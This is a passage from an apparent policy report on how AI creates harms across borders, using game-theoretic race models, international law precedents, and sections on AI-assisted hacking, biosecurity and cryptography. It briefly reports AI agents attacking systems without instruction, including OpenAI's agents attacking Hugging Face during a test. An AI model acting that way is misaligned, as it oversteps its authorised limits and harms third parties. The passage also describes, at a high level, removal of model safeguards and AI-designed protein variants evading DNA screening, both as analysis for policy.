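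When AI displaces workers in another country, their losses usually come with gains for someone else. If an American AI service takes customers from a call centre in Manila, the workers lose wages and the customers save money. But the Philippine government cannot tax customers in Chicago to support workers in Manila, as it could if both were in the Philippines. Dafoe adds that the costs of being displaced by a technology like AI are often hard to identify, which makes them hard to insure against. A country that loses jobs may therefore have a fair complaint about who gets the gains, even if the gains are larger than the losses.

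Export controls are harder to classify. The narrower definition excludes the harm to China because it is deliberate, but the harm to other countries is a by-product. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the controls forced Japan and the Netherlands into the contest. It puts the cost to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, but this figure includes American companies, and the essay does not show how it was calculated. Still, a Dutch company that loses a sale because of American policy has not lost it to a better competitor, so its loss is closer to the fishermen's than to the old bakery's.

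### Two states and a risky deployment

Suppose that two states, A and B, can each deploy a new AI system early. Each deployment is worth 10 to the state that makes it and carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident in which each state loses 60, so it gives each state an expected loss of 6. If only one state deploys, it can expect 10 − 6 = 4 and the other can expect −6. If both deploy, each gets its own benefit but bears the risk from both systems, so each can expect 10 − 6 − 6 = −2. The table gives A's expected result first.

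| | B deploys | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deploys | −2, −2 | +4, −6 |
| A waits | −6, +4 | 0, 0 |

A does better by deploying whether B waits (4 instead of 0) or deploys (−2 instead of −6). The same is true for B, so both deploy and end up worse off than if both had waited. This can happen even if neither is aggressive or mistaken.

To see what causes the conflict, let *b* be the benefit, *p* the chance of an accident, *L* the deployer's own loss and *M* its neighbour's. A state that counts only its own losses deploys if *b* is greater than *p* × *L*. The two states together gain only if *b* is greater than *p* × (*L* + *M*). They are in trouble when

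*p* × *L* < *b* < *p* × (*L* + *M*),

which here means 6 < 10 < 12.

If the chance of an accident falls to 5 per cent, both states can deploy and each expects to gain 4. If it rises to 20 per cent, a deployer's own expected loss is 12, so neither deploys. The conflict exists only when the chance is between about 8.3 and 16.7 per cent. Cutting the chance from 10 per cent to 8 would be just enough to end the conflict, so states do not need to make a system perfectly safe. The conflict would also end if evidence convinced each government that the system was too dangerous for its own people.

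Better containment removes the conflict too. If the neighbour loses less than 40 in an accident, the benefit outweighs the total expected harm. A benefit above 12 has the same effect. The states could also agree that whoever causes an accident must compensate the other. Each would then face an expected loss of 12 from its own system, so both would wait. A promise to wait would not be enough alone, because a state that breaks it still gains 4.

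The example leaves out developers' choice of how much care to take. It also assumes that everyone knows the risk. In practice, nobody knows whether the risk from a new AI system is 5 per cent or 20 per cent, and the right decision depends on which it is. An optimistic government may therefore impose a large risk on its neighbours while believing that it is small.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

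Protection from such accidents is a public good, because everyone benefits when a disaster is prevented, including states that did nothing to prevent it, and nobody can exclude them. Each state is therefore tempted to free ride by leaving the work to others. The strength of that temptation depends on how the states' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways efforts can combine. If three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 8, the level of protection is 15 when efforts add up, 2 when only the smallest counts, and 8 when only the largest counts.

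Climate change is the standard case of a total-effort problem, because the outcome depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit. The same is true of some AI safety work, such as finding faults in software used worldwide or reporting incidents so that others can learn from them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, puts the development of common safety standards in this category. It warns that if too few countries take part, developers may move to those with lighter rules.

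Treaties can overcome free riding of this kind. In a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) describes Barrett's comparison of two environmental agreements. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, and nearly all joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 richest countries, so more than 150 others could free ride. Anomaly replies that the costs also differed, because substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer were cheap and substitutes for fossil fuels were not. Safety measures for AI will likewise be easier to agree on if they cost little.

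Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, points out that one failure to isolate a patient there could have let the disease keep spreading. Free riding is a smaller problem when the result depends on the weakest effort, because a country that does too little ruins the result for itself as well. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that people free ride least in this situation and most when only the best effort counts.

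Some states care less than others or can do less. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that any number of parties can settle on the right level of care if they all have the same costs and benefits. If they differ, the party with the lowest benefits relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very careless. The remedy may be to help the least careful party. For example, some countries could not eliminate smallpox alone, so others had to pay for it. Even this was a struggle, although Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, reports that the benefits were more than 400 times the costs.

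Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to AI, since an unsafe system built anywhere could harm people everywhere. They conclude that every country where companies develop or deploy AI needs basic monitoring and safety skills. Danzig's proposal to help opponents control their own technology follows the same logic. But such help makes little difference if a state is already able to develop AI carefully and prefers to move faster.

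The least careful developer largely determines the risk, but the others also add to it. Suppose that nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 27 per cent. It would fall to 20 per cent if the nine became perfectly safe, and to less than 10 per cent if the tenth became as careful as the others. People who say that restraint is pointless because China (or America) will go ahead anyway are assuming that only the least careful developer affects the risk. In the example of A and B, restraint by one state spares both of them an expected loss of 6, whatever the other does.

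Under the best-shot rule, a single success benefits everyone. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) puts the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in this group, alongside defence against asteroids. If one country found a reliable method, it could publish it for all the others to use.

Economists disagree about how well the world supplies such goods. Barrett is hopeful about asteroids, because a rich country would gain enough from deflecting one to pay for the job alone. Hirshleifer found that free riding is worst for goods of this kind. They can both be right, because the outcome depends on how much any one state gains. Suppose a safety method costs 50 to discover and is worth 30 to each of three states. Together they would gain 90, but no state will pay for it alone. If the method is worth 60 to one of them, that state will pay, and the others will get it free.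 A government that took the danger from its own AI seriously might therefore fund a great deal of safety research without any treaty.

It might not share the results, though. Blomquist and colleagues point out that much safety research also makes AI more capable. A better understanding of a model's inner workings, for example, may help engineers build a stronger one. They think states could more easily share testing methods, plans for responding to incidents and ways to shut systems down. A safety method also protects people only if developers use it. If it makes a model slower or more expensive, some developer will be tempted to leave it out, and safety will again depend on the least careful developer.

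Barrett's full list, which Grace reprints, also includes mutual restraint, where states supply the good by not doing something, as with nuclear weapons. The example of A and B is a case of mutual restraint. It needs no funding, but it is hard to enforce.

Blomquist and colleagues also see a danger in calling AI safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's job, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may escape blame. Poorer countries may also suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as many did in the climate negotiations. The three rules help with the first problem because they show that different parties have different duties. For instance, the leading developers can best make the discoveries, while every state that hosts advanced AI has to meet a minimum standard of care.

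### What the law offers

The best-known case on cross-border pollution began with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States. Its sulphur fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide the rest, under a convention reprinted in *Trail smelter case* (1941).

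In *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for the years up to October 1937. They held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. They found Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. They also ordered the company to install instruments that measured sulphur in the air, and to control its emissions according to the readings and the weather.

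The Trail Smelter arbitrators refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". Economists draw almost the same line between real damage and losses that come through the market. A state that sued over jobs lost to foreign AI would probably get nothing.

The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case about air pollution, so they relied heavily on decisions of the US Supreme Court. They had jurisdiction over Canada only because Canada had consented. The two countries were also friendly, and the source of the smoke was obvious.

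Later law has turned the principle into a general duty to prevent serious harm across borders. In 2010 the International Court of Justice treated this as a duty of due diligence in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. A state must therefore take reasonable care but does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles under which states should require permission for dangerous activities, assess the risks and warn the countries that might be harmed. The articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they fit an escaped pathogen much better than an AI agent that copies private files. States have not made them into a treaty.

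Space law is stricter. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for the damage it does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, mostly for finding and removing the debris. Although the rule was clear and the satellite was known to be Soviet, the Soviet Union did not agree to pay until 1981, and then only 3 million, about half the claim, without admitting liability.

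Applying the satellite rule to AI would make A and B wait, but by Varian's analysis it would also give victims less reason to protect themselves, because they would be fully compensated. This does not matter for satellites, since people on the ground can do little about falling debris. But a hospital can install security updates and keep backups. When safety depends on care by both sides, Varian finds that courts should set a standard of care and make a party pay only if it fell short. International law's duty of due diligence is a rough version of this, although no court has decided what the duty requires of a state whose companies build frontier models.

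### An open-weight model that criminals misuse

Suppose a company in state A publishes the weights of a new model. Six months later, criminals in state C remove its safeguards and use it to hack hospitals in state B. The criminals intended the harm, but from the company's point of view it is a by-product of a lawful business. State B asks state A to pay for the damage.

B would struggle to bring a claim against A under the Trail rule. The criminals ran the model on their own computers, so A's company has no records, and B would have to prove which model they used. B might also have to show that they could not have carried out the attack with a different model. The Trail arbitrators had a similar problem when they could not tell how much of the forest loss was due to fumes and how much to fires and logging. The attack also did not come from A's territory. B has a more direct claim against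 C for failing to stop the criminals, though C may be too weak to stop them or to pay.

B's best argument would be that A did not take reasonable care before the release. This argument probably fails if A required tests and the model passed them, but it is stronger if A knew of the danger and did nothing. A government that makes companies register their releases in advance, as China now does, would find it harder to claim ignorance. A could not reduce the harm at its source afterwards, as the smelter's owner did by cutting emissions, because thousands of people would already have copied the model.

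A treaty modelled on space law would make B's claim much easier, but it would count only the harm from a release and leave out the benefits. Singapore built Sea-Lion on open weights, and open weights helped Hugging Face fight off OpenAI's agents. Researchers anywhere can study an open model without asking its maker's permission. These benefits are positive externalities, so a company that had to pay for all the harm from its release, but received nothing for most of the good, would publish too little.

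The benefits can change the answer in the example of A and B. Suppose A's deployment is an open release that is also worth 7 to B. If A releases alone, it still expects 4, and B now expects 7 − 6 = 1. Both are better off than if A had waited. B's gain is only an average, though, and the patients in B's hospitals may not be the people who benefited from the model.

The effect of releasing another open model also depends on what is already available. If criminals can download five similar models, a sixth adds little danger, and probably less benefit than the first did. The first release at each new level of capability matters most, such as the first open model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. The weakest-link rule fits this case almost exactly, because once one developer publishes such a model, criminals can get it however careful the other developers are.

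So a government that wants to limit harm to other states should concentrate on those first releases. It could require companies to test them, warn other states, and give hospitals and the people who maintain important software a few months with the model before everyone else gets it. The delay would do little harm to most users, since they could usually buy access to a closed model of similar ability in the meantime. But it would protect the hospitals only if no developer in another country published a similar model first.

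## When AI combines with other technologies

AI has made hacking cheaper, and criminals could use an open-weight model to attack hospitals abroad. AI may also help people alter a biological virus or break encryption. But the agencies responsible for diseases and encryption were not set up to oversee AI companies, and most AI rules do not cover either field.

### What counts as convergence

Convergence means combining AI with another technology so that each changes what the other can do. The test is whether control of one now depends on control of the other. Most uses of AI do not meet this test. A railway that plans its timetable with AI may run its trains better, but an inspector can still check the brakes without knowing anything about AI.

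Existing controls on a technology may only partly work once it can be combined with AI. For example, governments restrict access to dangerous viruses. These restrictions still work against someone who has an AI model but no virus, though less well if the model can help that person make one.

### Cyber operations

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers take software that companies use to test their own defences and connect it to a cheap open model, or to illegally resold access to a closed one. The model then searches a network for weaknesses and learns from its failed attempts. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness exploited in these attacks and thought good security practice would have prevented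 nearly all of them. The attacks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, though that could change if someone writes a quieter tool.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI gave no count, so the size of the rise is unclear. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, unlike in the July incidents, when agents attacked without instruction.

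One of the main tools is Artex, a free security-testing program released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that it disappeared from the software site GitHub on 8 October. A count of Artex control panels visible on the internet found 8,427 by late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers, but the takedown did not stop the tool from spreading.

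Less skilled attackers probably gain the most from AI, because it does work that used to take expertise. States gain too, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC chief's estimate of their current share of attacks. The models attackers need are easy to get. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) compares GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A US government centre estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models in hacking overall.

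China's draft export catalogue would ban exports of AI technology for writing malicious code and restrict exports of that for finding software flaws. But it exempts technology that is already public, and anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since late August. Hacking therefore passes the test for convergence, since a government that wants to limit who can carry out a serious attack now has to consider who can get a capable model.

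The autumn attacks also understate what the best models can do. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws.

### Does attack or defence gain more?

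Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers gain more from AI than defenders do for now. Martin (2026) reports his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or fails, so an AI agent can tell when it has succeeded, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal and has to work on systems that people are using. A bad firewall rule can shut down a business as effectively as an attacker could, so a person has to approve each step.

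The FBI nevertheless advises organisations to let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, and to have people review its actions afterwards. This is compatible with Chismon's argument if the action is easy to undo. Disconnecting a hospital's whole network might do far more harm than locking one employee out for an hour.

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Each fix reaches everyone who installs the update.

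Attackers can compare a security update with the old code to learn what flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install an update. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack, the company is protected 16 days before they are ready. If AI lets them do it in one day, the company is exposed for 13 days. So AI can favour attackers for a while even if it finds flaws equally well for both sides.

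PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers who examined it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

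Defenders did well in that case, partly because big websites have staff who can act within hours. A water company with twenty-year-old control equipment may not be able to update it at all. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI against such old equipment on a large scale by 2028. Attackers will probably have the advantage until organisations replace it, which will take longest in small organisations and poor countries.

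### Biology

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and their shape largely determines what they do. AI can now propose new proteins for purposes such as attaching to a virus and blocking it. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could also design proteins, with some help from specialised models. About 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. Drug companies and patients could gain a lot, but someone could use the same methods to redesign a toxin.

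A person who wants to make a toxin or a virus usually needs DNA, which laboratories order from specialist suppliers. Many suppliers check each order against the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to produce tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The variants had different sequences but were likely to keep the same shape, and some screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

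That is a big improvement, but someone could submit many designs. If each has an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is about 78 per cent. But an alert supplier would notice a customer whose orders kept failing, and a design that passes the check may not work. Wittmann and colleagues tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Still, how well DNA screening works now depends partly on what AI can design.

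The evidence on whether AI helps people make dangerous pathogens is mixed. In 2025 Götting and colleagues gave practical questions about virus experiments to OpenAI's model o3 and to expert virologists. The model got about 44 per cent right, while the experts got about 22 per cent right on questions in their own specialities. But laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks like those needed to build a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

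The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but today's models are far more capable, so relying on the trial without repeating it would be unwise.

States have more reason to cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks than on hacking. A government can use hacking tools to spy on its rivals, but a contagious virus could easily infect its own people. The most likely users of such a virus are therefore small groups that do not care about this risk. These groups also stand to gain most from AI advice, since a state's weapons scientists already have much of the expertise. An outbreak could spread to any country, including those that screen every order for synthetic DNA.

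The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. Screening of DNA orders has been voluntary in most countries, so a buyer refused by one supplier can look for a less careful one.

China's draft catalogue has five biomedicine entries. According to Yicai Global, it would ban exports of technology for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing them by serial passage, in which researchers grow a microbe through many generations and select the traits they want. These are sensible safety measures. The draft would also ban the sale of Chinese companies' manufacturing platforms for gene therapies but let the companies license them abroad, which looks more like industrial protection. None of this would affect what a foreigner can learn about pathogens from a Chinese open model.

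### Cryptography and quantum computers

Much of the encryption that protects messages and bank accounts relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, could solve the problems behind today's most common codes. Nobody has built one yet, but governments are already replacing those codes because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. For example, if replacing a code takes five years and a suitable quantum computer is twelve years away, a message sent just before the change that must stay secret for ten years will be readable three years too early.

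The main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST chose lattices with extra structure, made of repeating blocks, to keep the codes efficient.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices. One of its unreleased models had found the attack, which needs a quantum computer. For a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, so larger blocks add much less security than cryptographers had thought. Leaving out constants and using base-2 logarithms, the attack takes 2<sup>64</sup> steps for a block of 256 and 2<sup>81</sup> for a block of 512, whereas an attack that took 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would go from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>.

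The new attack's constants make it impractical, though. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the NIST standards. Older attacks would take far less computation, and even those are infeasible. The standards also get stronger by adding blocks of 256 rather than by enlarging the blocks, so the new attack's main advantage does not directly apply to them.

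The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon. It still advises people to move to the new codes, because a much smaller quantum computer could break today's. It also wants NIST to approve more alternatives that use different mathematics. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC also kept its timetable. The research also helped defenders, because some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

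This is an unusual form of convergence because the attack requires a machine that does not yet exist. An AI discovery can still make that machine more valuable, and once a company publishes the discovery, the first state to build the machine gets the benefit.

### Disclosure or secret use

Two days after Anthropic published its research, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting codes now in use. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery "new" and "valid". Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the codes, but said there was no immediate threat.

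Rivals often use the same encryption. A government that learns of a weakness in it can keep the weakness secret and read its rivals' messages, but its own citizens and companies stay exposed if someone else finds it. If the government publishes the weakness, it loses a source of intelligence. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that this process is biased towards secrecy.

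Keeping a software flaw secret has gone badly wrong before. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government secrets, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Attackers soon built the tool into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many people had not installed it.

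AI makes it less attractive for a government to exploit a weakness in secret, because after one company's model finds the weakness, another's may soon find it too. If Chinese models are about four months behind, the secret might last only months, and the government would gain much less from it. The lag for unreleased models could be quite different, however.

But immediate publication is not clearly right either. Websites can install a PHP fix in a day, whereas replacing a cryptographic method across banks, satellites and old devices takes years. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Publishing every detail now would help attackers for much of that time.

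US officials have chosen something in between, urging a faster change of codes without saying what was wrong with the old ones. This also leaks information. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advice that a widely used family of codes, 256-bit elliptic curves, is probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He may be wrong. As *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out, the NSA did not say that these codes had weakened, and its current rules do not approve them for the most sensitive US systems.

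Soghoian also reports that the NSA has imposed a halt on AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. He thinks this is unwise and will not work. An American halt does not bind Chinese laboratories, and it stops research that could reveal which replacement codes are safe. The halt shows how closely AI and cryptography are now linked, since an agency that wants to control knowledge about codes now has to control what AI companies study.

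### Separate rules for connected technologies

A single general-purpose model may be able to attack a network, advise on a virus experiment and look for weaknesses in encryption. Governments usually divide responsibility for these dangers among a cybersecurity agency, a health ministry and an intelligence service, and leave exports to a trade ministry. The treaties and export control lists are separate too. The Biological Weapons Convention does not deal with software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, covers encryption and some hacking tools, but China is not a member.

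Each body may therefore judge its own part of the risk reasonably while nobody considers the total. Suppose three agencies examine a planned open release of a model. Each finds a 2 per cent chance of a disaster in its own field and is willing to accept 3 per cent, so all three approve. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 6 per cent, and an agency that assessed all three risks together might have refused.

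Some people would still rather act through existing bodies, and they have a good case. DNA suppliers can stop a dangerous order whether or not an AI model designed it. Software updates and new codes protect people from human attackers as well. These measures do not require Washington and Beijing to agree about AI. A new AI agency would have to learn three difficult subjects and might get in the way of people who already know them.

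The existing bodies are probably the best place for most of the practical defences, but they need AI companies to tell them what a new model can do before its release. Somebody also has to add up the risks. Anthropic gave its lattice results to members of the expert panel on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. That was enough time to assess an attack that nobody can yet carry out, but replacing a code that someone can already break would take much longer.

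## Why competition can lower safety: the formal models

A developer usually has to give up some speed or capability to lower risk, which is known as the safety–performance trade-off. For example, a company that delays a release so that others can prepare may lose its lead.

The trade-off is older than AI. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, feared that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that igniting the atmosphere was improbable, though some worried until the first test in 1945. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb, and Germany turned out to be far from having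 one.

In the earlier example, states A and B could only deploy a system or wait. Researchers have built models that also let states choose how careful to be, vary how much states know about each other, or give them unequal starting positions. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state can do better by changing only its own choice.

### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

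Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

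A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works. Enmity runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
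| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win. A team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, so a team with a smaller chance of winning has less to lose by neglecting safety. Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

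Knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. But if a leader knows that a rival is close behind, its lead limits how much safety it can choose without falling behind. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

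More knowledge or more teams can sometimes lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. Extra teams can make a race safer when capabilities are private and vary a lot, because only weak teams take risks and they rarely beat several rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

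These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure "capability" on this scale. They show only which way the risk moves when something changes.

### When a laggard uses an unsafe technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a technology race between two states. Each state's knowledge of the technology grows at random through three levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (if it knows enough) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of victory, at the price of a higher risk of disaster. The technology is safe at the top level of knowledge.

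A state that is behind may not want to wait for that. In a simpler version of their model, suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Victory is worth 0, defeat −0.6 and disaster −1. If the laggard deploys its crude technology, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of losing. Deploying is therefore worth −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.4, which is better than −0.6, so the laggard deploys. If the chance of winning were only 5 per cent, deploying would be worth −0.61 and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if the chance of winning were still 40 per cent but defeat were worth only −0.1, because deploying would then be worth −0.15.

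So a laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and still has a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. A runner who is level with the leader can win honestly, and one who is too far behind to win gives up. A neck-and-neck race can therefore be safer than one with a small gap. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but they treat safety only as a handicap, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a state that catches up also learns to use the technology more safely.

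Under a policy of denial, controls that keep a hostile rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than having no controls or having controls strong enough to make the rival give up. Chinese developers are about three months behind, which might put them in this dangerous range, but only if a three-month-old model could still win the contest. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to adjust the gap and would rather reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

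They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their worked cases, with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. This is a reason to be careful about partial fixes, for example to autonomous weapons that states now consider too unreliable to use. It is a weaker objection to AI safety research in general, because companies already deploy their most powerful models, or something close to them.

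### When openness makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck, and use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead matters. A state that is 0.2 ahead after accounting for what it gives up for safety has a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20.

States usually take more risks in more decisive races, because a small sacrifice of safety raises their chance of victory more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. Two states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they sacrifice safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In the main example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when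 it is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He could not prove it, and the US Air Force privately guessed that he might have hundreds by 1959. Because the true number was secret, the Americans believed they were badly behind and hurried to build their own. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the case of the satellite Sputnik, however, openness started the race, because the Americans could see from the launch that a close rival had just passed them.

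These cases illustrate the idea but hardly test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose only four, and their model describes invention, which is a different activity from building a thousand missiles.

Still, the result complicates Kreps's case for openness. States can already see much of each other's AI through published tests and open-weight models. This visibility is reassuring if a lead of a few months decides little. But if Aschenbrenner is right that such a lead decides everything, two close rivals can learn from the same tests exactly how much safety they must give up. A government therefore needs a view on how decisive the race is before it can sensibly choose between openness and secrecy.

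Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state's safety efforts then protect both, so each relies more on the other's and the danger rises. This is more realistic than assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, while the race was still undecided.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

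Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In a trust game, often called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up should go after a rabbit.

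*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, shows how one game can turn into the other. Two countries each choose between a careful and an accelerated route to AGI, and exactly one gets there first. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If they choose the same route, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

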